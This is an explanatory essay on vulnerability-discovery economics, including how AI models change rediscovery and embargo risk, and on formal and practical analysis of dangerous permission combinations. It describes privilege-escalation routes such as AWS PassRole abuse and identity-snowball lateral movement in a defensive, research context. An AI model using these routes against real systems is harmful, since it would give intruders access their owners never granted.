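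Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), used the reliability model to compare attackers with defenders. Suppose publishing a program's source code makes its flaws ten times quicker to find. The defenders then do the equivalent of ten times as many tests before release, so each of the attacker's tests is a tenth as likely to succeed. But the attacker also does ten times as many tests a day, and the two effects cancel. Anderson concluded that making flaws easier or harder to find affects both sides equally. In a later summary, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, he added that most real systems depart from the model's assumptions in important ways.

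By the same argument, an AI model that speeds up everyone's search tenfold would not favour either side. This holds only if defenders search with it as much as attackers do and their fixes reach users. Neither condition holds for an old program that its maintainers last examined with older tools, so the attacker gets the whole benefit of the faster search until the maintainers search the program again.

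### More machines or a better method

In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) found a similar pattern in real fuzzers. They collected more than four CPU years of runs by two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs. To simulate twice as many machines, they halved every time stamp in the records. This assumes that the machines share discoveries instantly and lose no time to coordination, so the true cost of using more machines would be higher.

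Adding machines was a more efficient way to find the same flaws sooner than to find new ones. On a benchmark of 25 programs, each with a known vulnerability, one machine took an average of 5 hours and 40 minutes to find the vulnerability, while 512 machines would take less than a minute. Each doubling of the machines uncovered roughly the same number of additional flaws, so finding new ones at a steady rate requires exponential growth in machines.

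Böhme and Falk illustrate this with a hypothetical case. Google has stopped finding bugs in its software with 25,000 machines, so it uses 2.5 million for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker then runs the same fuzzers on 250 million machines for a month and finds at most five more. Böhme and Falk say that an attacker with 5 million machines, twice Google's number, has a chance of about 15% or less of finding even one. Their own rule implies a higher chance, because five bugs for a hundredfold increase in machines is about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

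Extra machines helped even less on some programs. On the network analyser Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. The XML library libxml2 was an exception, as its coverage rose suddenly late in the run. When Böhme and Falk extended the run to three months, coverage grew steadily in two separate phases.

The exponential cost depends on a few flaws being very easy to hit and many being very hard. If only one flaw remained, or if all were equally easy to hit, doubling the machines would roughly double the chance of finding one until that chance was high.

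Böhme and Falk did not study language models, but their result suggests that a model would stay on this curve if it made every flaw easier to find by the same factor. A 1,000-fold improvement would have the same effect as using 1,000 times more machines. In the program with *k* = 50, that would be a one-time gain of about 345 new flaws (50 × ln 1,000), and finding the next 345 would require another factor of 1,000.

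To do better, a model has to find flaws that older tools rarely or never could, such as the login bypasses that fuzzers miss. The first of these flaws take the model little effort to find. When the same model runs again on the same code with the same instructions, it mostly repeats earlier findings, and each new flaw takes more runs than the last.

Security researchers who commented on Böhme and Falk's results made a similar point about fuzzers. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, wrote that better ways of generating inputs can cut the cost of finding a bug by orders of magnitude. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* extends the argument to AI, claiming that each better model can find flaws that no earlier tool could, so the supply is nowhere near exhausted. AISLE points out that continuous automated analysis still finds bugs in the same targets after a decade, and that brokers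 pay more for exploits despite better tools, up to $9 million for a chain of iPhone exploits. The company has a commercial interest in flaws remaining plentiful. Broker prices also depend on demand and on Apple's defences, so they are weak evidence about the cost of discovery.

### How often two parties find the same flaw

The best-known low estimate of rediscovery comes from RAND's Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017). They studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private research group and found that other people made about 5.7% of the underlying flaws public each year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) gave a higher estimate. They studied more than 4,300 vulnerabilities in browsers, Android and other open-source software, and estimated that 15% to 20% were found independently by at least two parties within a year.

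The two studies counted different events. Ablon and Bogart could detect a rediscovery only if somebody published it, so they missed flaws that a second group found and kept secret. Their collection also came from skilled specialists who wanted flaws that would last. Herr, Schneier and Morris counted duplicate reports to the software's developers. Many people search browsers and phones for flaws, often with similar tools and for a cash reward, and their duplicates are more likely to involve the easier flaws. The lower figure is more relevant to a carefully chosen secret exploit, and the higher one to an ordinary bug report on popular software.

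Both figures are low compared with the reliability model's prediction for two searchers who use the same method. In the program with *k* = 50, a first searcher finds about 460 bugs in 10,000 random tests. A second searcher who runs 10,000 tests of the same kind on the original program also finds about 460, but doubling the total to 20,000 tests uncovers only about 35 new bugs. The other 425, or 92%, are repeats. Both searchers find the easy bugs, even if they never communicate. Rates of 5.7% or 20% suggest that human searchers have mostly looked in different places, used different methods or stopped early.

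### The embargo at higher search rates

If the chance of rediscovery is the same every day, a rate of 5.7% a year gives a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.057)^(90/365), or about 1.4%, that someone else finds the vulnerability during a 90-day embargo. If other people search *m* times as fast, the exponent becomes *m* × 90/365.

| Yearly rediscovery at today's search rate | Over 90 days | Ten times the search rate | A hundred times |
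|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (Ablon and Bogart) | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| 15% (low estimate of Herr and colleagues) | 3.9% | 33% | 98% |
| 20% (their high estimate) | 5.4% | 42% | over 99% |

If the search rate rose tenfold, a maintainer would have to shorten the embargo to nine days to keep the risk at 1.4%. If it rose a hundredfold, the embargo would have to be about 22 hours, and few maintainers can write, test and release a fix in that time.

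Assuming a constant daily chance of rediscovery can understate the early risk and overstate the later risk. In the Android data of Herr, Schneier and Morris, other finders reported 13.9% of flaws again within 60 days, 20% within 90 and just over 21% within 120. The 90-day figure is far above the 5.4% in the table. Most duplicates arrived early, perhaps because they involved flaws that were easy to find and because nobody reports a flaw again once the fix is out.

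For hard flaws, the constant-rate model may exaggerate the effect of faster search. Suppose 6% of flaws are so easy that someone almost always finds them again within a year, and the other 94% are practically out of reach. The yearly rediscovery rate would be close to 5.7%, but searching a hundred times as fast with the same methods could not raise it above 6%. The table's 76% holds only if every flaw is equally easy to find, which Böhme and Falk's data contradict. Unless the new tools also make the hard flaws easier to find, it makes more sense to treat 76% as the high end of a range that starts near 6%.

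### When everyone uses the same model

If two searches are independent, a flaw the first one finds is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Searches with the same AI model are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that in every hundred flaws there is one easy flaw, which a model has a 90% chance of finding, and 99 hard ones, each of which it has a 0.1% chance of finding. A run then has about a 1% chance of finding a randomly chosen flaw. But about 90% of the flaws it finds are easy ones, so a second run by someone else will find, on average, about 81% of the first run's discoveries.

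If *p* is the model's chance of finding a given flaw in one run, the chance that a second run repeats a discovery is the average of *p*² divided by the average of *p*. The more *p* varies between flaws, the further this exceeds the average of *p*. A researcher who finds a flaw with a widely available model should therefore expect others to find it soon, even if flaws of that kind used to stay secret for years.

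Direct measurements of this overlap are scarce. The same-day duplicates seen by the kernel maintainers fit the prediction, as does a PHP flaw that three parties reported within six weeks in 2026. *SoK* also cites a related benchmark on writing software. Engineers sometimes run several versions of a program side by side so that an input that breaks one may not break them all. In the benchmark, three versions written by language models gave only 0.43 of the benefit that independent versions would have given. Finding flaws is a different task, but the result suggests that separate runs of language models share weaknesses.

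Users can reduce the overlap by giving the model different instructions, tools or parts of the code, or by using different models. A private model may also find flaws that no public one can.

The overlap is a problem for embargoes but helps a maintainer who searches first. In the example, a maintainer who runs the model once before release and fixes the flaws it finds removes about 81% of those an attacker's run would have found, and further runs remove more. The overlap hurts governments and criminal groups that store zero-days, because flaws that a common model can find won't stay secret for long.

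### Sparse or plentiful flaws

Finding and fixing flaws protects users only if it noticeably reduces the number that attackers can still find. Bruce Schneier called flaws *sparse* if a search could eventually find most of them and *plentiful* if it could not. If a program has 100 usable flaws, fixing 50 removes half of the attacker's options. If it has 100,000, fixing 50 removes 0.05%, and publishing the details may do more harm than the fix does good.

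*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (Eric Rescorla, 2005) looked for signs that searchers were using up the flaws in a program, which should make the rate of discovery fall as the program ages. It found no clear fall in mature software and questioned whether finding flaws was worth the effort. *Milk or Wine* (Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter, 2006) reached a more hopeful result. It followed OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers are known for careful audits, over seven and a half years, and separated flaws in old code from flaws that came in with new code. Reports of old flaws became significantly less frequent, but the decline was slow, and half of the old flaws took at least 2.6 years to come to light.

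The reliability model can account for both results. With constant effort, discoveries fall in proportion to 1/*t*, so a program yields about half as many in its tenth year as in its fifth. If cumulative search effort doubles every year, discoveries stay level at about 0.69*k* a year. Rescorla's data could therefore reflect increasing effort to find a slowly shrinking supply of flaws, and the decline Ozment and Schechter found could have occurred while many rare flaws remained undiscovered. Neither study measured search effort well enough to confirm these explanations.

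Rediscovery rates also give an estimate of the total number of flaws, much as biologists estimate a fish population from how many fish they catch twice. If two searchers each find 100 flaws and have six in common, the estimated total is 100 × 100/6, or about 1,670. If they have 80 in common, the estimate is 125. The calculation assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two users of the same model might share 80 findings because the model can find only 125 flaws, while attackers using other methods could find thousands more.

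*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) discusses the theoretical possibility that flaws are dense in the mathematical sense, meaning that there is always another between any two, so the supply would never run out. In practice, it matters more whether flaws become too expensive for attackers to find. *SoK* found no sign of exhaustion in the public records of 2026, which include many old, severe flaws. It also notes that forecasts of an early end to the surge assume that flaws are sparse. New tools would uncover a burst of old flaws whether flaws are dense or sparse, so a single year's records cannot show which view is right.

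### Why most possible attacks never happen

Attackers leave most vulnerable systems alone. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by the attacker's average return. An attack that would work on some people may still lose money overall, because the attacker usually can't tell in advance which targets will be profitable and has to try it on everyone. For example, some people use their pet's name as their bank password, but finding out the names of a million people's pets costs more than the accounts it would open are worth.

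An attack is profitable if *sG* > *C*, where *s* is the chance of success against a typical target, *G* is the gain from a success and *C* is the cost per target. Suppose a criminal could break into any of 1,000 clinics at a cost of $500 each, and one clinic in 50 would pay a ransom of $10,000. The average return is $200 per clinic, less than the cost, so the criminal does not attack, even though every clinic is vulnerable and 20 would pay. If automation cuts the cost to $50, attacking all 1,000 becomes profitable, and the 980 clinics that would not pay are also damaged. Attacks can therefore rise suddenly when a gradual fall in cost takes it below the average return.

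The size of the fall depends on which costs remain. If $300 of the $500 goes on collecting and laundering ransoms, automating everything else still leaves the criminal with a loss. Rodriguez and colleagues propose looking for such bottlenecks among the steps of an attack. They would track the cost of each step with a "basket of cyber goods", much as statisticians use a basket of groceries to measure inflation. AI could make one of these steps, vulnerability research, much cheaper, since experts can take months to find a zero-day.

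Florêncio and Herley's reasoning applies to criminals who attack large numbers of people for money. A spy who wants one ministry's files can spend far more on a single target and has probably never relied on cheap attacks.

### When both sides search harder

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Their simple model of software attacks predicts that this added investment helps attackers at first and defenders later.

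Suppose a program has ten equally hard flaws, and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. The attacker can use a given flaw only if it finds the flaw and the defender misses it, which happens with probability *p*(1 − *p*). If *p* is 1%, the attacker has about 0.1 usable flaws on average. At 50% the average rises to 2.5, and at 99% it falls back to about 0.1 because the defender has found nearly everything.

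If some flaws are much harder to find than others, the later advantage to defenders may take a long time to arrive. Under the formula of Brady and colleagues, an attacker who runs as many tests as the defender finds *k* ln 2 flaws that the defender missed, which is also how many more the defender would find by doubling the tests. With *k* = 50, that is about 35 flaws, whether each side runs a hundred thousand tests or a hundred million. This is another form of Anderson's balance, and it lasts until the searches begin to exhaust even the rarest flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's later stage then begins, but nobody knows how close any large program is to that point.

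In the meantime, the outcome depends on how much each side searches relative to the other. If the attacker runs *m* tests for each of the defender's, the attacker finds *k* ln(1 + *m*) flaws that the defender missed. An attacker who searches a tenth as much as the defender finds about five, and one who searches ten times as much finds about 120. These figures are too low wherever fixes take weeks to write and install, because the formula treats a flaw as closed once the defender has found it. A large software company can probably search its own products more than most attackers do, but two volunteers who maintain a widely used library probably can't unless someone gives them the computing time.

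## Formal results on permissions that are safe alone and unsafe together

A combination of permissions can give an attacker access even if the code has no bugs to find. Suppose a clinic lets its receptionist edit the on-call rota, and a separate rule lets anyone on the rota open patient files. The receptionist can add herself to the rota and read every file.

Checking permissions one at a time cannot rule this out. Editing the rota is harmless if the clinic uses it only to decide whom to phone, and opening files to on-call staff is harmless if only the head doctor edits the rota. A reviewer who looks at either permission alone sees the same thing in a safe clinic as in an unsafe one, so must give the same answer for both. *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security* (Jones, Lipton and Snyder, 1976) makes a similar complaint about "secure" systems that attackers had broken within hours.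 The systems' rules looked simple but could interact in very complex ways, and informal arguments for their safety overlooked the details that attackers used.

### The access matrix and the safety question

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave the problem a precise form. They record a system's permissions in an *access matrix*. It has a row for each *subject*, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each *object*, meaning anything a subject can have rights to. Subjects count as objects too. At the clinic, part of the matrix looks like this:

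| | Rota | Patient files |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionist | edit | (empty) |
| Doctor | member | read |

Permissions change through *commands*. A command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights and, if they all do, carries out a fixed list of operations. An operation can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. The clinic has two commands:

- Put on rota: if one person has "edit" for the rota, add "member" to any person's cell for the rota.
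- Open files: if a person has "member" for the rota, add "read" to that person's cell for the patient files.

The receptionist runs the first command on herself and then the second, and "read" appears in the empty cell.

The *safety question* is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell of the matrix that did not contain it. Harrison and colleagues' version covers every cell. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, distinguish six versions, including the one an administrator would probably ask, which is whether a given user can ever get a given right to a given object.

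The test is useful only if it leaves out people whom the owner trusts not to give the right away. Otherwise almost every system would count as unsafe, because the owner of a file can share it. Harrison and colleagues therefore delete trusted subjects from the matrix before applying the test.

### Why no algorithm answers it for every system

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Their proof turns a *Turing machine*, a simple mathematical model of a computer, into a set of permissions. The machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a table that gives the next move for each combination of state and symbol. No algorithm can decide for every such machine whether it will ever enter a chosen final state.

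The construction has four parts.

1. Each tape cell becomes a subject, and each subject has the right "own" over the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The subject under the head also has a right that represents the machine's current state.
3. Each line of the machine's table becomes a command. If the machine should replace X with Y, change from state *q* to state *p* and move left, the command tests for *q* and X, deletes both, adds Y, and adds *p* to the subject on the left.
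4. When the head moves past the last used cell, a command creates a new subject.

At most one command can run at any moment, so the permissions change in step with the machine. The right that represents the final state appears only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm for the safety question could therefore decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. Tripunitara and Li repaired a small gap in the proof, for machines that start in the final state, and showed that the safety question for a given user and object is also undecidable.

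*Decidability* (2014), a set of university course slides, points out that the unsafe systems are recursively enumerable, so a program that tries every sequence of commands, shortest first, will eventually find a leak if one exists. If none exists, the program may run forever without establishing that the system is safe.

Although safety is undecidable in general, it may still be possible to prove a particular system safe. Harrison and colleagues compare this to ambiguity in programming-language grammars. No algorithm can detect ambiguity in every grammar, but language designers routinely prove that their own grammars are unambiguous. The clinic's administrator can do the same kind of proof after taking "edit" away from the receptionist. The only command that adds "read" requires "member", the only command that adds "member" requires "edit", and no command adds "edit". If only trusted people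 hold "edit" at the start, nobody else can ever give the receptionist access to the files.

### Restrictions that make the question decidable

Researchers then looked for restrictions on commands that would make the question answerable for a whole class of systems. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* summarises several of the results.

| Restriction | Safety question |
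|---|---|
| None | Undecidable |
| Each command does one operation | Decidable |
| Commands cannot create subjects or objects | Decidable, but probably only in exponential time |
| Commands cannot delete rights or destroy anything | Undecidable |
| The same, and each command makes only one test | Decidable |
| Only the take-grant rules | Decidable in linear time |

Each of the clinic's two commands performs only one operation, so an algorithm can decide whether the system is safe. Most real systems have commands that perform more than one. For example, creating a file and recording its owner takes two operations in one command.

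Tripunitara and Li found a mistake in the original proof for one-operation commands. Harrison and colleagues had ignored deletions, but under their definition a user who loses a right and gets it back counts as a leak. The corrected proof still limits the length of the sequences that must be searched, though the number of possible sequences can be enormous. If a system with ten users, ten files and three kinds of right is unsafe, a leak appears after at most about 860 steps. When the commands are part of the input, the problem is *NP-complete*, which means that checking a proposed leak is easy, but every known method of finding one can take exponential time in the worst case.

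Every real computer has finite storage, so the safety question is decidable in principle, but even a small system has too many possible access matrices to check one by one. With ten users, 20 objects (including the users) and three rights, a matrix has 600 yes-or-no entries, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰, possible matrices.

### Take and grant

The take-grant model replaces arbitrary commands with four fixed rules. It represents a system as a graph in which arrows run from the holder of a right to its target. *Take* lets a subject copy any right its target has, and *grant* lets a subject give its target any of its own rights. The other two rules let a subject create new subjects or objects and remove its own rights.

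Even these rules have surprising combinations. Suppose Dana can read the payroll and has "take" over Omar, who has no rights over Dana. Rights seem to flow only from Omar to Dana, but the two can reverse the direction:

1. Omar creates a mailbox and keeps "take" and "grant" over it.
2. Dana takes the "grant" right over the mailbox from Omar.
3. Dana grants the mailbox the right to read the payroll.
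4. Omar takes that right from the mailbox.

Bishop concludes that a "take" or "grant" arrow between cooperating subjects has the same effect whichever of the two labels it has and whichever way it points. Subjects linked by such arrows form an *island*, in which each member can get any right that another member has. *Bridges*, certain paths through passive objects, connect islands.

A user who lacks a right can get it if and only if four conditions hold: something already has that right, a subject can extract it from there, a subject can deliver it to the user, and a chain of bridges connects the islands of these two subjects. A program can check these conditions in time proportional to the size of the graph, even though subjects can create any number of new objects. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, gave a linear-time algorithm for graphs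 that contain only subjects. Jones and colleagues covered graphs with passive objects too.

The test assumes that everyone cooperates, which is too pessimistic for many offices. *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model* (Snyder, 1980) therefore defines *theft* as a transfer in which no original owner grants the right itself. An owner may still take part unwittingly, such as by granting something that looks harmless. The paper also shows how to calculate the smallest number of subjects that must act. In the payroll example the number is two, because Omar must create the mailbox and Dana must fill it.

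The speed comes from a narrow set of rules. The take and grant rules cannot express a condition such as "only on-call staff may receive this right". *Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, had to extend the model before using it to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system.

### A function with someone else's rights

Cloud services provide a common modern example. A *role* is a named set of permissions that a program can use while it runs, and a cloud *function* is a short program that the provider runs on request. AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles* explains that a developer who creates a function with a role on Amazon's cloud needs permission both to create functions and to pass that role. The function then runs with the role's permissions, which may differ from the developer's.

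Suppose Alice is allowed to create functions, run them, and pass the company's export role to them. The export role can read the payroll storage bucket, but Alice has no access to it.

| | Function service | Export role | Payroll bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | create, run | pass | (empty) |
| Export role | trusts | | read |

In Harrison and colleagues' terms, the first command tests for "create", "pass" and "trusts". It then adds the function as a new subject and gives it the right to use the export role. The second command tests for "run" and the function's right to use the role, then lets the function read the bucket. Alice wrote the function, so she can make it send her the records, which the company never gave her permission to read.

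Alice's own cell for the payroll bucket stays empty throughout, so a checker that examined only that cell would classify the system as safe. Harrison and colleagues handled this kind of indirect reading by having the command add "read" to the user's cell and immediately delete it. The temporary entry marks when data passes to the user, and their definition counts it as a leak. The definition that Tripunitara and Li find more intuitive requires the right to remain after the command ends, so it would miss Alice's access. Bishop treats rights and information separately, with its own set of rules for when one subject can learn what another can read.

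AWS warns its customers about this case, in which a service acting for a person uses rights that the person lacks. The route works only if the role trusts the function service and belongs to the same account, and if Alice's permission covers that role. Datadog's *User with privilege escalation by actions 'lambda:CreateFunction' and 'iam:PassRole' and 'lambda:InvokeFunction'* describes an automated check for the worst case, in which one user holds the three permissions for every role and can obtain full administrative rights. AWS also warns that anyone who can both create a role and attach any policy to it can escalate their own permissions.

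### Counting combinations

An organisation with 200 permissions has 200 × 199/2 = 19,900 pairs and 200 × 199 × 198/6 = 1,313,400 groups of three. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each combination needs about 41 working weeks for the pairs and 55 working years for the groups of three. Adding one permission creates 200 new pairs and 19,900 new groups of three, so the reviewer would never catch up.

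A program that checks a thousand combinations a second can check all the pairs in 20 seconds and all the groups of three in 22 minutes. Groups of ten would take it about 700,000 years, so checking every combination eventually becomes impractical for programs too.

Good analysis programs avoid listing combinations of permissions by starting with the rights an attacker already has, applying every rule whose conditions those rights meet, and adding the results. They repeat this until nothing new appears. In Alice's case, the program adds the function in the first round and access to the payroll in the second, without checking any combination that includes her permission to book meeting rooms.

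### Attack graphs

An *attack graph* shows the routes an attacker could take through a network, given its permissions, known vulnerabilities and the connections between machines. Oleg Sheyner and colleagues built such graphs in 2002 with a *model checker*, a program that explores the states a system can reach. They described the network, specified that the attacker must never reach a certain goal, and collected the sequences of actions that broke this requirement.

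Each state records everything the attacker has and everything that has changed in the network. With 100 yes-or-no facts, there can be 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰. In the same year, Paul Ammann, Duminda Wijesekera and Saket Kaushik avoided most of this growth by assuming *monotonicity*, which means that an attacker never has to give up anything already gained. The order of the steps then matters much less, and a program needs to record only whether the attacker can reach each fact. With 100 facts and 500 possible attack steps, it makes at most 100 passes over the steps, or 50,000 checks.

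MulVAL, which Xinming Ou, Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel presented in 2005, works this way. It describes the network in Datalog, a simple logic language, and derives every conclusion that follows from the facts and rules. Monotonicity alone would not make this possible, because the safety question is undecidable even for systems that never delete anything, if they can keep creating subjects. MulVAL also uses a fixed list of machines, accounts and programs. An analyst modeling cloud functions can often use one function per role to represent all the functions an attacker might create.

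The monotonicity assumption is sometimes false. An exploit may crash the server that the attacker needs next, or a password reset may lock the attacker out of another account. A monotonic analysis then reports routes that do not work, which wastes a defender's time but does little harm. Missing a real route is worse, and this can happen when a rule depends on the absence of something, such as a policy statement that blocks access. An attacker who deletes the statement gains access, but an analysis that ignores deletions misses that route. Analysts can avoid this by adding "the attacker can remove the block" as a separate fact.

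### The confused deputy

In the cloud example, Alice gets a service to use rights that she lacks. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an older version of the problem at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" and says he changed inessential details.

Tymshare kept its compiler in a directory called SYSX. According to EPFL Graph Search, the compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX because it recorded statistics there, and the directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it.

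*The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler with two sources of authority, one from the user and one from the company. When the user chose the billing file, the compiler should have used only the user's authority to write to it. But the compiler's request contained only the file's name, so the operating system could not tell which authority the compiler was using. It checked only whether the compiler had permission to write to the file, and allowed the write because it did.

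*Capabilities* remove this confusion. A capability is an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and permits its use. A user who wants debugging output hands the compiler a capability for the output file. The user has no capability for the billing file, so cannot hand one over. Amazon's rule about passing roles similarly checks whether the user, and not just the service, may use the role. AWS advises customers to name particular roles in the permission to prevent the confused deputy problem. If the permission covers every role, the check always succeeds.

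A program can pass its capabilities on, and the recipients can pass them further, so using capabilities does not settle the safety question. Take-grant graphs describe this kind of transfer.

### Separation of duty

Businesses have long tried to prevent dangerous combinations by dividing work among people. David Clark and David Wilson made *separation of duty* central to their 1987 model of commercial security. According to the University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security*, they argued that most companies care more about correct records than secret ones, and that an important safeguard is to stop any one person from completing a sensitive sequence of steps alone. For example, one clerk prepares a payment voucher and another issues the cheque.

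If the rule is that no single person may hold all the necessary permissions, an auditor can check each employee in turn. Stronger rules take more work to verify. Suppose a bank has 500 employees and requires at least four people to complete a large transfer. The auditor has to show that none of the 20,708,500 possible groups of three holds all the permissions between them. Searching for a small group that covers every permission is a form of the *set cover* problem, and no known method solves that problem quickly in every large case. Proving a violation is easy, because the auditor only has to name three people who together hold all the permissions.

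Some companies want a more flexible rule, under which a clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue cheques for others, but never for a voucher that the same clerk prepared. An auditor cannot tell from a list of permissions whether the company obeys this rule, because the clerk needs both permissions. The system has to record who handled each voucher, and the auditor has to check the program that applies the rule. The rule also breaks monotonicity, because preparing a voucher removes the clerk's right to pay it.

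Each check describes the permissions at one moment. If a clerk can edit the list of people who issue cheques, the separation lasts only until the clerk adds their own name, so the auditor must still answer the safety question. Separation of duty also assumes that different accounts belong to different people. One person who controls either two accounts or two software agents with an account each can complete the sequence alone.

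### Secure parts, insecure whole

Connecting two systems can create a leak even if each is secure alone. Daryl McCullough proved this in 1988 for a security property called *generalised noninterference*. Roughly, a system has this property if people without clearance cannot learn anything about secret inputs from what they see.

In McCullough's counterexample, each of two machines counts the secret messages it receives and those it sends at random. At some point it stops counting and publicly outputs whether the total is odd or even. This output reveals nothing about the secret inputs, because the machine's random messages could have made the total either odd or even.

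The two machines are now connected so that each sends all its secret messages to the other, and both stop counting at the same time. The first machine also receives secret messages from outside. Every message between the machines adds one to both totals, so the totals differ only by the number of outside messages. If one machine announces "odd" and the other "even", anyone who sees both announcements can conclude that an odd number of secret messages came in from outside, which neither announcement reveals alone.

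McCullough also proposed a stricter property that still holds when systems are connected. Designers can therefore build secure systems from secure parts, but they need to show that their definition of "secure" also applies to the combined system.

Government networks had a more practical version of the problem. Assessors might approve one computer to keep top-secret data from users cleared for secret, and another to keep secret data from users cleared for confidential. If the two are connected, an attacker who defeats both can move top-secret data down two levels, although the assessors approved each computer to protect against a drop of only one. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives an algorithm that finds such routes. It takes on the order of *CD*²*U*² + *LDU* basic steps for *C* computers, *D* classes of data, *U* classes of user and *L* links, or about 30,000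 for 100 computers, four classes of each kind and 300 links.

### What a language model adds to a solver

A solver such as MulVAL's logic engine is complete for the rules it has, so if it finishes without finding a route, none exists in the model. Its answer can still be wrong about the real system. Bishop distinguishes a *safe* model from a *secure* system, which must also implement the model correctly. Someone also has to write the rules, and some are hard to find. According to SRA Labs, AWS has no official list of the actions that also require permission to pass a role, so developers have to work out for themselves which ones do.

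A language model can read manuals, source code and error messages and suggest rules that the analyst has missed. It can also guess who is meant to have access. The access matrix doesn't show that an analyst like Alice should not read payroll records, but the bucket's name and the company's written policies might. A solver can search for violations only after someone states this restriction as a goal.

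The model may miss rules or invent them. An invented rule produces a false route, which a test on a copy of the system can expose, but a missing rule produces no warning. Missing rules matter more to defenders than to attackers. If a system has ten dangerous routes and a model has an independent 90% chance of finding each, a defender using it will miss at least one about 65% of the time. An attacker with the same model is almost certain to find at least one.

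Analysts can have a language model propose rules and forbidden outcomes, then use a solver to search every consequence, which the model cannot do on its own. The solver's guarantee still covers only the rules that a person or model has written down.

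## Permission combinations in deployed systems

In an office network, people can create dangerous combinations of permissions just by logging in. After Alice enters her password on a Windows machine, the machine keeps a ticket that lets it act for her elsewhere on the network. An intruder who takes over the machine can use the ticket. If Alice has administrator rights on ten other machines, the intruder can take those over too, collect the tickets of the people using them, and use those tickets to reach more machines.

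In *Heat-ray*, Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009) of Microsoft named this an *identity snowball attack*. They measured how far one could spread inside a single large organisation, using eight and a half days of data from March 2007.

### Company directories

Their graph contains 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 groups of accounts. An arrow means that whoever controls the first item can also control the second, and there are four kinds:

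- from a machine to an account that logged in on it
- from an account to a group it belongs to
- from an account to a machine it administers
- from a group to a machine it administers

The graph has about 4.5 million arrows. It is an attack graph, like those in the work on model checkers and MulVAL, but the only software flaw in it is the one the intruder used to compromise the first machine.

Dunagan and colleagues picked 1,000 machines at random from those that somebody had logged in to. From 981 of them, an intruder could follow the arrows to more than 1,000 other machines. The researchers kept the exact numbers confidential. They also ran a calculation that favoured the defender, in which each ticket disappeared immediately after the login and the intruder had to wait for the next person to log in. From the median starting machine, the intruder still reached more than 700 machines within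 a day.

Many of the permissions behind these routes once made sense. An administrator might give a large group rights over a demonstration machine because nobody has chosen the presenter yet, then forget to revoke those rights. An administrator who changes jobs may keep rights over servers from the previous job.

The paper's program, Heat-ray, looks for small sets of arrows whose removal would cut off large parts of the graph. It shows an administrator 900 proposals at a time and learns from the answers which changes would stop people doing their jobs. In the evaluation, the researchers themselves judged the proposals, using guidelines based on their work with the organisation's IT staff. Nine changes to group rights and 69 to automated scripts reduced the number of dangerous starting machines from 981 to 453. Ten rounds, which took less than three hours, reduced it to 41.

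Dunagan and colleagues compared this with simpler rules that used only the size and reach of each group or account.

| Change to the graph | Starting machines, out of 1,000, that still led to over 1,000 others |
|---|---|
| None | 981 |
| Powerful accounts may log in on only one machine | about 776 |
| 167 large, powerful groups lose their administrator rights | about 503 |
| Both of these | about 240 |
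| Ten rounds of Heat-ray | 41 |

Reviewing accounts and groups one at a time therefore left about six times as many dangerous starting points as analysing the whole graph. All the figures are calculated, as nobody carried out the attack across the organisation, where firewalls might have blocked some routes. The researchers studied only one organisation in detail because the data would show an attacker how to attack it.

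BloodHound, a free program that finds routes through Active Directory, made this kind of analysis routine. Active Directory is the Microsoft software in which many companies keep their accounts and groups. Andy Robbins, Rohan Vazarkar and Will Schroeder released BloodHound in 2016 at DEF CON, a hacker convention. All three were professional attackers whom companies hired to test their defences. In *Finding Our Path*, they list the Heat-ray researchers first under prior work. *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, presented at DEF CON in 2016, describes how testers worked without such a program. They collected passwords, checked which machines the passwords opened, moved on and repeated the process. They could see the whole route only after reaching the goal, and it might not have been the shortest.

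Robbins writes in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack* that BloodHound finds in seconds what used to take days or weeks by hand. He is describing his own tool, but the claim is plausible because computers search graphs of this size quickly. People now mainly collect the data and decide which relationships count as arrows in the graph. BloodHound first covered a few relationships in Active Directory and has since added certificate services, Microsoft's cloud directory and routes between the two directories.

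SpecterOps develops BloodHound, sells a commercial version of it, and tests companies' defences. Its *State of Attack Path Management* (2025) describes companies in which every ordinary user had administrator rights on every workstation, sometimes for years. Nobody noticed because the users never tried to use those rights. An intruder with one of their accounts could have taken over the workstations within moments. The companies had unknowingly relied on nobody trying unusual combinations of permissions.

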